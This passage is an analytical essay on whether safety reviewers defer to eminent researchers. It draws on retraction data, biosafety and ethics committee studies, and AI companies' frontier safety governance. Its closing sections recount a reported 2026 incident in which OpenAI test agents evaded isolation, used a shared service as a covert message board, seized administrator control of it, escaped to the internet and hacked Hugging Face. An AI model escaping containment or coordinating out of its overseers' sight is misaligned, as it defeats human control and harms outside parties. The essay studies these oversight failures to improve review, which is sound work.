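These cases are famous because they ended badly. Suppose that stars lead 1,000 projects and reviewers defer to them on 600. If 2% of projects end in scandal whether or not reviewers defer, 12 scandals will involve deference and 8 will not. Someone who studied only the scandals would find deference in 60% of them and might blame it, even though it made no difference. If deference doubled the risk to 4%, 24 scandals would involve deference and 8 would not, so they would find it in 75%. Nobody could tell 60% from 75% by studying three or four cases. To judge whether deference raises the risk, researchers would also need to know how reviewers behaved in the hundreds of projects that ended without scandal.

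Misconduct also has to be discovered before it becomes a scandal. Martin Blume, editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society, told Physics Today that the *Physical Review* journals received 6 to 12 accusations of misconduct a year and that very few concerned invented data, "although we don't know what's not being caught".

After patients have died, hindsight can also make a bad reference look like a clearer warning than it was. Innovative surgeons can make enemies, and nobody has counted how many excellent ones had references like Macchiarini's. Heckscher and colleagues accept that the references alone didn't make it wrong to hire him. They criticise the university for not investigating further, which is a fairer complaint because it doesn't depend on how things turned out. Asplund's team likewise tried to judge each decision by the knowledge and rules of the time. Some failures are clear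 even by that standard. The law on ethical review already existed in 2011, although the hospital disputed that it applied, and an unsupported self-description was a poor basis for renewing a contract in 2013, whatever happened later.

The inquiries provide much better evidence of how deference works than of how often it happens. The emails to the department head are direct evidence that a leader's known wishes can settle a formal decision before it is made. Hamsten's decision is a documented example of an institution commissioning independent advice and then giving more weight to the accused man's unchecked reply. One well-recorded case is enough to prove that such things can happen at a respected institution.

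### Retractions among eminent scientists

Retractions are the nearest thing to a count of misconduct cases. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) matched a database of retracted papers to lists of the 2% most-cited scientists in each subfield in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*. Times Higher Education's *Top researchers in India, China more likely to have retractions* reports that 4% of scientists on the 2023 list had at least one retraction, as did 3.3% on the career-long list. Only about one in 100 had two or more.

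Members of the same team later compared these scientists with everyone else who had published at least five papers. *Retraction Prevalence and Gender Imbalance Among Highly Cited Authors and All Authors*, by Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, reports that 3.3% of the highly cited scientists and 0.7% of the rest had at least one retraction. Highly cited scientists also tend to publish far more, which could explain this entire gap even if every paper had the same small chance of retraction. If an ordinary author has a 0.7% chance of at least one retraction, an author with 4.8 times as many papers has a chance of 1 − 0.993^4.8, or about 3.3%.

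A scientist can have a retraction without having committed misconduct. Some retractions follow honest mistakes, and databases occasionally assign a paper to the wrong person. A senior scientist with a large laboratory may also have a retraction because of something a junior colleague did.

Among highly cited scientists, retractions are most common for those who rose fast. Of those who began publishing after 2011, 8.7% of the men and 4.9% of the women had a retraction, compared with 4.2% and 3.0% of those who began between 2002 and 2011. This may mean that a young researcher with spectacular results, like Schön or Obokata, deserves more checking than one with a long record. But it could also be that faults are detected more often in recent papers, or that people are reluctant to pursue older and more powerful scientists, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

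*Top-cited scientists linked to quarter of retracted RCTs*, in the limbic, reports that 163 scientists on a list of the most cited over whole careers have ten or more retractions, fewer than one in a thousand of those listed. In a commentary on the same research, other scientists pointed out that the worst offenders came to light because their institutions followed up complaints and editors confirmed that the original data were missing. So a low retraction rate could mean that a university's stars are honest, or that it doesn't investigate them. If deference protects eminent scientists from inquiry, it also lowers their retraction rate, so the rate is not a reliable measure of that deference.

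### Who pays for a retraction

Senior scientists have more reason to check their colleagues' work if they will share the blame for its faults. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that after a retraction, citations to each of an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with similar papers by others. The loss disappeared when authors reported the error themselves.

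Eminence seems to affect the damage from a retraction in two opposite ways. In 2017 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger reported that eminent scientists lost more citations than less distinguished ones after retractions for misconduct, but about the same after retractions for honest mistakes. But in 2019 *The Retraction Penalty* found that within teams, eminent co-authors suffered little damage and less eminent ones suffered a good deal, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. Readers may assume that the junior person made the mistake.

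The pattern is less consistent in other studies. *Costly Collaborations* (2014) found that co-authors of fraudulent papers lost 17.6% of their relative citations, a result of borderline statistical significance, while co-authors of papers with honest errors had no overall loss. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found a severe loss for first authors who had falsified or fabricated data, but no effect on their institutions or on scientists who had worked with them only on other papers.

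A scandal can do harm beyond lost citations. Karolinska lost its vice-chancellor. Sasai took his own life in August 2014, and BioPharma Dive reported that RIKEN later announced disciplinary measures against senior scientists and its director of human resources. Still, if readers usually blame the junior author, a star who puts their name on a junior colleague's paper risks less than the colleague and has less reason to ask for the raw data.

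## What do biosafety and ethics committees show about reviewing powerful colleagues?

Biosafety and ethics committees are better evidence than scandals of how reviewers ordinarily treat powerful colleagues, because they judge colleagues' plans routinely and most of those plans end without incident. They also resemble internal review at an AI company, since scientists decide whether other scientists at the same institution may do something dangerous. But much of the research on these committees describes ones that barely functioned, which is a different problem from deference, and the few studies that touch on deference disagree.

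### How a biosafety committee works

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews experiments with engineered genetic material and, at most institutions, other dangerous biological work. Since 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, has required the institutions it funds to have one. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that a committee must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution.

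The project lead first describes the experiment and its dangers. The University at Albany, for example, tells applicants on its *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC)* page to supply a risk assessment. The lead also proposes one of four containment levels, which range from an ordinary laboratory for harmless microbes (level 1) to a sealed one for the deadliest pathogens (level 4). The committee can accept this level or demand a higher one. A biosafety officer, usually an employee of the institution, inspects the laboratory, advises the researchers and prepares papers for the committee.

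Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) describes how biosafety review worked at Virginia Tech under Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the committee there. Applications ran 50 to 100 pages. Adelman gave each one to members who knew the subject, or to someone at another institution if nobody at the university did. The committee also discussed the researcher's experience and training. Containment depends partly on the people doing the work, so a biosafety committee has good reason to ask who they are, but asking also allows reputation to influence the review.

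NIH's rules are guidelines and don't have the force of law. NIH can demand changes and, in theory, withdraw funding. But an NIH official told Undark that the agency didn't audit the committees, because auditing "isn't really our role as a funder".

### What the surveys counted

In May 1987 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which investigates for Congress, sent questionnaires to the chairs of all 312 registered biosafety committees. Its report, *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), gives the answers of the 261 who replied. About 70% thought that outside members made the review of colleagues' proposals more impartial. But the chairs were judging their own committees, and most of the outside members also had backgrounds in genetic engineering.

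The chairs were less confident that they saw all the research needing their approval. Thirty-five per cent of those at universities and other public-sector bodies, and 26% of those at companies, thought it at least somewhat likely that such research was going on without their knowledge. GAO had some evidence that this was happening. In 1984, researchers at 25 universities were considering releasing engineered organisms into the environment within five years, but in 1987, 16 of the 25 chairs said their committees had reviewed no such proposal and expected none in the next two years. Some of the researchers may have dropped their plans.

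The chairman at Montana State University didn't expect any such proposals either. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, who held the university's only endowed research chair, put engineered bacteria into elm trees on campus to see whether they would fight Dutch elm disease, although the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told him he needed its permission first. He wrote to the biosafety committee almost four weeks after starting. The chairman had earlier asked every department to report work of this kind, but Strobel hadn't answered. Strobel called his action "civil disobedience", and later said he had acted in haste and had been wrong.

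The committee called for strict sanctions rather than deferring to him, but the university's president gave him only a personal reprimand. The EPA told him to get committee approval and a co-sponsor for any future application. The chairman was disappointed. The president may have thought a reprimand was enough, since everyone agreed that the risk had been low, or may have been reluctant to punish a star. GAO's account is consistent with both explanations.

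Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group opposed to biological weapons, collected the next large body of evidence. In 2004 he asked 390 committees, by Undark's count, for their minutes, which NIH rules required them to supply. Many refused, and some had no minutes to send. *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007), submitted to Congress, describes what the refusals concealed. Utah State University's committee held its first meeting only after his request arrived. Its leaders then gave the members a list of at least 48 projects that the committee had supposedly approved over the previous six and a half years. At North Carolina State University, the outgoing chair had reviewed and approved every project alone for a year. The committee was supposed to provide a second opinion, but it depended on one junior faculty member who was about to take a job elsewhere.

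The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* covers a Sunshine Project survey of 439 committees, which rated public oversight as "adequate" at fewer than 5% of them. The survey measured how committees responded to requests for information, so a committee that questioned every researcher closely but withheld its minutes would have failed. According to GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a repost on a campaign site, NIH and the committees replied that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines.

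Hammond then worked with Margaret Race, an ecologist who advised NASA on quarantining samples from Mars. In 2006 the Sunshine Project asked every registered committee for three years of minutes. From the replies, Hammond and Race picked 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or above and checked whether the minutes recorded a review of each federal grant that seemed to need such a laboratory. The minutes recorded reviews of all such grants at two institutions, most at 11, fewer than half at 28 and none at 27. The other 32 institutions had no such grants.

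Hammond told Congress that nobody could fully match grants to reviews at 98% of these institutions. That figure includes the 32 that had nothing to match. Among the other 68, the minutes were complete at two (3%) and recorded no relevant review at 27 (40%). Those results are still very poor, but 73% of the committees didn't routinely name the organisms they discussed, so some of the missing reviews may have taken place without leaving a record. Race and Hammond published their survey in 2008. In a talk that February, *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (Race, 2008), Race called for the immediate improvement or replacement of the whole system. Hammond's own aim was to reduce the number of laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens.

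Researchers who were not campaigners also found problems. Undark describes surveys from 2002, 2007 and 2010 in which many committees failed to train their members or approved projects without the full committee's input. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to ensure that the relevant experiments reached the committee.

A shortage of staff may explain some of this. In a later national survey, *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee to support the biosafety committee, compared with 85% for IRBs, which review research on people, and 86% for the committees that review research on animals. A biosafety committee without staff probably has to rely more on what the project lead writes, even if its members feel no special respect for the lead.

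These surveys counted committees' minutes, members, training and staff but didn't measure deference. A committee can have all four and still accept a famous colleague's word. The surveys do show that poor oversight can often be explained without deference, for example when a committee never meets.

### Ebola at level 3

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's biosafety committee let Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist there who was well known for his influenza research, work with Ebola genetic material at containment level 3. His team had full-length DNA copies of the virus's genetic code, without two proteins that could set off the growth of an infectious virus, and wasn't handling live virus (CIDRAP News' *Wisconsin lab broke Ebola rules, watchdog group says* (2007)).

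Kawaoka then asked to move the work down to level 2, so the university's biosafety officer, Jan Klein, asked NIH for guidance. NIH answered that the work belonged in a level 4 laboratory, which the university did not have. The university disagreed with the ruling but stopped the work on 28 October 2006, and Kawaoka sent the projects to a level 4 laboratory in Winnipeg. The public heard about it almost a year later, when the Sunshine Project posted emails about the case on its website. The group argued that federal rules required level 4 for Ebola genetic material unless scientists had made it permanently incapable of reproducing.

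James Tracy, an associate dean at the university, defended Kawaoka's request as reasonable. He said scientists at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the same material at level 2, and that federal agencies seemed to have different standards. Rob Weyant, who directed the CDC programme that regulates dangerous pathogens, partly supported him. Weyant said Ebola's genetic material was much less hazardous than the virus, and that turning the DNA copies into an infectious form was possible but not easy. He said CDC researchers did work with such material outside level 4, although it was unclear whether any did so at level 2.

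The evidence doesn't establish that the committee deferred to Kawaoka because he was a star. Qualified people disagreed about how to classify the material, and the committee's view was close to the CDC's. The published accounts don't show what the members asked Kawaoka, or whether they would have let an unknown virologist work at level 3. They may have examined his argument and found it convincing, or they may have relied on his word.

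More distant reviewers hadn't objected either, though NIH was funding the research and CDC inspectors had visited the laboratory. The disagreement surfaced only because Kawaoka asked for less containment. If he had accepted level 3, the work might have continued there for years. Klein's part in the case is more encouraging, because a biosafety officer who doubted an eminent scientist's request could ask an outside body instead of having to win an argument with him, and the university accepted that body's answer.

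### Saying no to senior people

Zach Adelman had more direct experience of the authority gradient. Soon after he joined Virginia Tech's committee in 2007, NIH decided that it wasn't working properly and made its members re-review all the relevant research on campus. Researchers had grown used to what Adelman called "rubber-stamping". He became chair while he was still seeking tenure, a permanent post that he could get only with the approval of senior colleagues. As chair, he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their plans weren't good enough, and some of these conversations became confrontational. He became convinced that committees can work if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university.

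This is one man's account of his own work. NIH's intervention may also have made refusals easier, since he could point out that the university had already been in trouble. Still, his experience suggests that a junior reviewer will not always give way.

Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, heard about a similar confrontation when he interviewed 46 people who led, ran or sat on IRBs at 34 institutions. In *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* (Klitzman, 2011), one interviewee describes a vice-dean who tried to use his position to get a favourable review of his study. The interviewee said the board looked more cautiously at his later research, since he had tried to win an exception "because of who he or she is".

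In *The Ethics Police?* (Klitzman, 2011), a second paper from the same interviews, an interviewee says that researchers give their board less trouble because its chair also heads a department. Both papers label the speaker IRB9, so the board that stood up to a vice-dean probably had a chair with considerable power. The same interviewee also said that nobody in the institution could overturn the board's decisions. A board with a junior chair and weaker rules might have reacted differently. An interview study also can't show how often boards give in, because people are more likely to describe the pressure they resisted.

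But the other members may defer to a powerful chair, and somebody still has to review the chair's own department.

Safety staff usually have less rank than anyone on the committee. In fieldwork published in 2011, Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey studied how such staff dealt with professors at a research university. The staff could rarely just give a professor an order. The effective ones asked open questions about how the laboratory really worked, gathered accounts from different people in it, and looked for practical changes that would bring the work closer to the rules. In a 2015 comparison of two groups of safety specialists, Huising found that scientists cooperated more readily with the group that kept doing menial jobs in the laboratories itself.

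Regular visits give safety staff evidence that the project lead didn't write, which a committee member reading an application lacks. But the visits make it harder to stay detached, because an inspector who has spent years building a good relationship with a laboratory may hesitate to report it. A laboratory's cooperation is also only an indirect sign that it is safe.

### Trust in the applicant

The most direct evidence of deference comes from committees that review animal research. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) found only 12 empirical studies published since late 2012 that met its criteria. Two of them conflict on whether an applicant's standing matters. In interviews with 45 current or former members of US animal committees and IRBs, some members said they examined the quality of research less closely when they trusted the applicant's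 expertise. In a survey of 1,007 members of US animal committees, respondents reported that applicants' credentials had no effect on the quality of the review.

The interviews are more believable on this point, although that study was much smaller, because committee members have more reason to deny a weakness in their own reviews than to invent one. Milford and colleagues also found that members described their work more favorably than the documents did. In one survey, members said they searched thoroughly for alternatives to using animals, but studies of applications, decisions and transcripts found that committees considered alternatives only sporadically.

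In 87 recorded discussions at 10 US committees, members often mentioned an applicant's credentials but said little about them. The transcripts can't show whether a short remark such as "she's done this many times" was all an experienced reviewer needed or a substitute for review.

The interviews concern trust in the quality of the science, not trust that the work is safe. American committees are often unsure whether judging the science is their job. Some treat a funder's approval as a sign that the research is worthwhile, much as Duke's committees relied on the journals.

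Researchers can't detect deference from approval rates. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) describes a study of Swedish animal ethics committees from 1989 to 2000, which approved the great majority of applications, 18.1% of them only after changes. Applicants who expect a strict review may submit better proposals, and nobody knows what proportion a good committee would reject. High approval rates therefore don't prove that committees don't work, though some critics take them as proof.

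Committees also often disagree with each other. Varga cites a 2001 study in which Scott Plous and Harold Herzog had US committees review animal research proposals that another committee had already judged. They found no significant relation between the two sets of verdicts. One lenient decision about a famous scientist is therefore weak evidence of deference, since it may only reflect which committee reviewed the proposal. To find an effect of fame, researchers would need to compare many decisions about well-known and little-known applicants with similar plans, as the experiments on journal reviewers did. Nobody seems to have done this for biosafety committees.

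### Close reviewers or distant ones

If reviewers are too close to the star researcher, an institution could send the review elsewhere. Some US studies already went to central boards, which review research for many institutions, so Klitzman asked his 46 interviewees about this option, and all of them preferred local review.

Some of their reasons were good. One board received a proposal for a study of parenting skills, based on the idea that young mothers living alone had nobody to teach them how to comfort a baby. The written plan showed no problem, but local members knew that the hospital the researchers had chosen took only private patients, so the women most likely to benefit would never hear about the study. The board urged the researchers to recruit elsewhere as well. Others valued informal conversations, in which a researcher could try out an idea before writing it down. One chair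 described telling a researcher to rewrite the plan instead of asking for more small exceptions.

Many also valued knowing a researcher's track record. One said that regional boards might get reports of past problems but would lack the personal "feel" and "flavor" needed for a more demanding review. A record of broken rules is useful evidence, but relying on a feeling about someone is risky because it can work for or against them and other reviewers can't examine it. Klitzman points out that knowing the researcher may also create pressure to approve the study.

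The interviewees ran the local boards, so they had a stake in the answer. They often said that local boards reflect their communities' values, but none gave Klitzman a clear example of two communities whose values differed. When boards reached different decisions, the cause was more often the chair's personality or a bad experience with federal auditors. Central boards also varied. Several chairs trusted the central board for adult cancer trials but disliked the one for children's trials.

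Using distant reviewers would address some causes of deference better than others. A reviewer in another city has little to fear from a vice-dean and doesn't need the star's computer code. But anonymous journal reviewers still favoured Vernon Smith, so distance doesn't stop people from trusting a famous name. Distant reviewers also depend more on documents, most of which the project lead writes.

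However, local members can share much of their knowledge with a central board, such as which patients a hospital accepts or how well a laboratory's ventilation works, and the board can ask for proof. Some institutions combine central and local review. The central board for adult cancer trials reviews a trial first, and local boards can then accept, change or reject its decision.

In Boston, any research in a level 3 or level 4 laboratory needs approval from both the institution's own committee and an independent one that the city's public health commission convenes. For the most dangerous work, the city council also has 30 days to raise objections. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the council had never used this power. She described a warm relationship with the commission but said that the local rules sometimes delay research and don't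 necessarily make anyone safer. The rules constrain her own university, and no study appears to have compared accidents in Boston with those elsewhere.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of US biosafety policy, wants an independent federal agency to take over enforcement from NIH. He argues that an institution reviewing its own research has a built-in conflict of interest, though he has served for 20 years on Rutgers' committee and says it works well. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* proposes a single agency that would conduct inspections and run a confidential hotline. The proposal would keep local committees to review and monitor research that others could misuse, which seems sensible because someone has to visit the laboratory.

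### New rules in 2025 and 2026

The NIH eventually addressed Hammond's complaint about secret minutes. New transparency rules that took effect on 1 June 2025 make each committee's member list public (CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*). Committees must also publish the minutes of all future meetings, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

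Published minutes could make deference easier to study. With enough of them, a researcher could compare how many questions committees ask senior and junior applicants, or how often each group gets the containment level it requests. Publishing minutes may also make members more careful about what they say, or encourage committees to record less. When Undark's reporter watched a committee meeting at NYU Langone Health in New York, a press officer and someone from the legal department also attended.

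On 28 July 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 rules on research with potential for misuse and on enhanced pathogens with a new policy (UCLA, 2026). It restricts some research abroad and "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which includes work to make a pathogen more harmful. According to Cobb (2026), the policy is based on the possible consequences of an experiment, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. This closes a loophole for unlisted organisms but requires more judgement. Reviewers can check a list on their own, but they may need the project lead's help to predict what an altered virus might do.

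NIH is also rewriting its guidelines. Its draft would cover all biological hazards as well as engineered genetic material, relax the rules for low-risk work and strengthen the role of the committees (NIH's *Request for Comment*). It would also require templates for minutes and accident reports, and NIH invited comments until 19 October 2026 (NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes*, 2026). In June, NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final policy that autumn. Standard templates would make it easier to compare committees, which was one of the main difficulties for Race and Hammond.

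### How review at AI companies compares

Review at an AI company has the same basic weakness as review at a university. The project lead writes much of the evidence, and the reviewers work for the same employer as the lead. The staff who check the containment may also have far less standing than the researcher who wants to use it.

However, biosafety reviewers share a scale for containment. The Wisconsin dispute was about whether some material belonged at level 2, 3 or 4, and everyone involved knew roughly what those levels meant. AI companies have no common containment levels for experiments, so a reviewer may have to argue about both the standard and the experiment. Biologists have also studied Ebola for decades, while many AI training methods are new.

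NIH has power over universities because it pays for their research, but it has no such power over AI companies, which are more like private biotechnology firms in this respect. GAO found that companies with registered committees followed the guidelines more closely than universities did. For example, 73% of them had adopted emergency plans, compared with 41% of public-sector committees. But registration was voluntary for most companies, and only about half of those doing this research had registered, so the more careful companies may have been more likely to register.

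Companies could also withdraw their committees from NIH's register. In November 2006 the Sunshine Project complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to release their minutes. By the following September, eight had provided at least some minutes and 17 had withdrawn from the register. A voluntary scheme for AI companies could lose members in the same way as soon as they disliked a request, which is one argument for compulsory outside audits.

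Secrecy also makes outside advice harder to get. Klein could send a question to NIH, and Adelman could send a whole application to a specialist at another university. Unless an AI company already has outside assessors with access to its work, the people best able to answer a reviewer's question may work for a competitor.

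## Who decides in AI companies' safety reviews, and on how many people does the decision rest?

On paper, one person at OpenAI and two at Anthropic make the final decision about whether a frontier model is safe enough. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to councils, but hasn't made clear which council has the last word. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists accountability as something these policies share because companies intend to have both internal and external oversight, but the companies arrange that oversight quite differently.

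### OpenAI

The main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company last revised in April 2025. Staff first write up what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, studies this evidence and recommends safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership", which an appendix defines as the chief executive or a designee, can then approve or reject the recommendation, so the decision can come down to one person's judgement. The chief executive also appoints the group's members, so they depend on the person they advise, though not necessarily on the researcher whose work they are judging.

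The Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and reviews these decisions. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, and the board can reverse the decisions.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It states that a model whose remaining risks are acceptable "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but it doesn't name who approves it and instead refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*. The company must write down why it considers the risks acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group and on outside experts "as available and appropriate". The *Frontier Governance Framework* does specify who may propose changes to it, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer.

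Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's recent restructuring, calls this second framework a watered-down version of the first. It points out, for example, that the newer document mostly covers models released to the public, while the older one also covers models that only staff use. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework in May, it said the older one was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. If so, the law doesn't require the company to keep most of its stricter promises.

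*Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, added safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to public release. Each review has to assess both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage and the board committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether a project lead could get through a review without the group looking at it. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the group has the final say if people disagree.

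OpenAI has yet to finish its framework for training safety cases and settle who writes and who judges them, so nobody can yet say whether the cases will make reviewers less dependent on the project lead.

### Anthropic

Anthropic gives much of the work to a single official, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, staff tested a new model for dangerous capabilities and sent a report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided together whether the model needed stronger safeguards and whether to release it. For high-stakes decisions, they would probably ask for comments from inside and outside the company first. Before a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose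 some of its directors. Neither body had to approve the release. Anthropic replaced this version of the policy in February 2026.

A chief executive who lacks the time or expertise to study the report may rely on the officer, and the decision then depends in practice on one person. The policy didn't cover disagreements between the two.

The officer also interpreted unclear parts of the policy and received staff reports that the company had broken it. The officer could therefore receive complaints about a decision they had helped make. Anthropic anticipated this problem and promised a way to send complaints about the officer to the board instead.

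In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded the company and is its chief science officer. He is a star researcher himself, known for a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably as they get larger. This makes it hard for a project lead to mislead or intimidate him, but it could also make his own mistakes harder to challenge. I know of no report that anyone at Anthropic has accepted a safety decision because Kaplan made it.

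### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and sets warning thresholds below them. Under the February 2025 version, staff who found that a model had reached a warning threshold had to write a response plan. As examples of bodies that might approve the plan, the framework listed Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model had reached a critical level, the appropriate body also had to find the safety case adequate before general release.

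Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist, has led the AGI Safety Council. The framework didn't explain how a council votes, which council prevails if two disagree, or whether the chief executive can overrule them. The Future of Life Institute still found the lines of authority unclear in summer 2026.

A star researcher may find it harder to dominate several councils than a single official. But with several councils, each member can assume that someone else is responsible, as in the Karolinska hospital's planning meetings.

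| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assembles the evidence | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Staff who test the model | Staff who test the model and write the response plan |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff and outside experts, when asked | Not clearly separated from approval |
| Who approves | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more councils |
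| Who can overrule | The board | The board hears first, but has no stated veto | Not stated |
| Where one person's judgement decides | Accepting or rejecting the group's advice | Interpreting the policy | No single person named |
| What remains unclear | When the Safety Advisory Group must examine a decision | What happens if the two disagree | Which council has the last word |

These procedures mostly cover models, whereas a university biosafety committee reviews individual experiments. The researcher in the opening example might never appear before anyone in the table, and three colleagues and a manager could settle the matter themselves.

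### What the board committee has done

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the clearest example in this system of a body that can halt a release. In November 2025 the Associated Press described it as a panel of four and asked its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, whether it had ever done so. He declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential.

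Kolter later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He added that its questions and requests for data had led to delays on many other occasions. He said the company hadn't resisted.

This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it is given, and some evidence against deference, since a reviewer asks for more data when the project lead's word isn't enough. But Kolter didn't say how many models the committee had reviewed, so it is unclear what share of reviews the two delays represent. The public also doesn't know how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. A company may accept delays without resistance because it respects its overseers or because the delays do it little harm. Kolter was also describing his own committee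 in a trial about whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, which gave him a reason to present its work favourably.

Critics doubt that the committee has the means to do its job. All its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help the non-profit oversee the company, although the non-profit had hired people for its grantmaking. The restructuring agreements require the company to provide whatever resources and staff the non-profit reasonably needs. Unless there are staff whom OpenAI hasn't mentioned, four people with other jobs have to judge frontier models using evidence that the company selects and explains to them.

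The committee members' other positions also matter, because a director who sits on both the non-profit's board and the company's may have to judge a release that they also want to succeed, though this doesn't necessarily make them biased. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the non-profit who didn't also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, which OpenAI completed in late October 2025.

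### The decision not to stop

Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the most important decisions were about whether to stop a test, and the table above doesn't list the people who made them.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes what its staff noticed beforehand. AI agents in separate tests were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they had found a way to exchange messages through a shared service that supplied them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. The report gives no further details of this discovery. Not For Private Gain writes that the discovery's significance "wasn't understood at the time".

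On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm because something inside the research network was searching for open connections. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and recognised that the agents were using the software service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The activity continued until the service crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, then spent two days blocking the routes the agents had used. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July. The following day, the agents got back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

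OpenAI linked its own models to the attack only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in and another alarm had gone off inside OpenAI. That alarm went off on 19 July, and about five and a half hours passed before responders began to stop the tests.

On-call staff identified the message board eight days before the repairs began. But during the repairs, according to OpenAI, the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Whoever allowed the tests to resume may therefore have thought the problem was faulty software, when the larger problem was that hundreds of agents were sharing what they learned. OpenAI's account doesn't name the person or group who approved the restart.

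### Why did nobody stop it?

OpenAI hasn't published the on-call staff's reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. One innocent explanation, though this is a guess, is that the staff may have taken an alarm about suspicious network activity as a sign that the test was working. That would be an easy mistake to make, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking.

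Halting one test for a few days would have been a minor setback, even if the staff were right that the activity was probably harmless. Under the doctors' threshold rule, a fairly small chance of the agents escaping would have justified the pause.

OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. Its case seems stronger for the restart than for the decision in June, because by July the company knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. In the company's defence, it had closed the holes it knew about, and the agents got out through another one. But it had learned what determined agents could do with one unknown flaw, so it had reason to expect that they might find a second.

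The outside investigation doesn't resolve this. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the sighting in May and the advice in June. The investigators concentrated on how the agents behaved, which they were well qualified to study. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the investigation's limits even more frightening than the attack.

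On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the Safety and Security Committee, which is at the top of the chain, would oversee the review of the incident and was receiving regular briefings. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes before the attack. If nobody had, the committee couldn't have used its power to halt a release in response to them in June.

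None of these accounts mentions a star researcher who vouched for the test or an executive whose wishes the responders followed, so the incident is not evidence of deference to either. Unreported deference is possible here, as it is in almost any decision.

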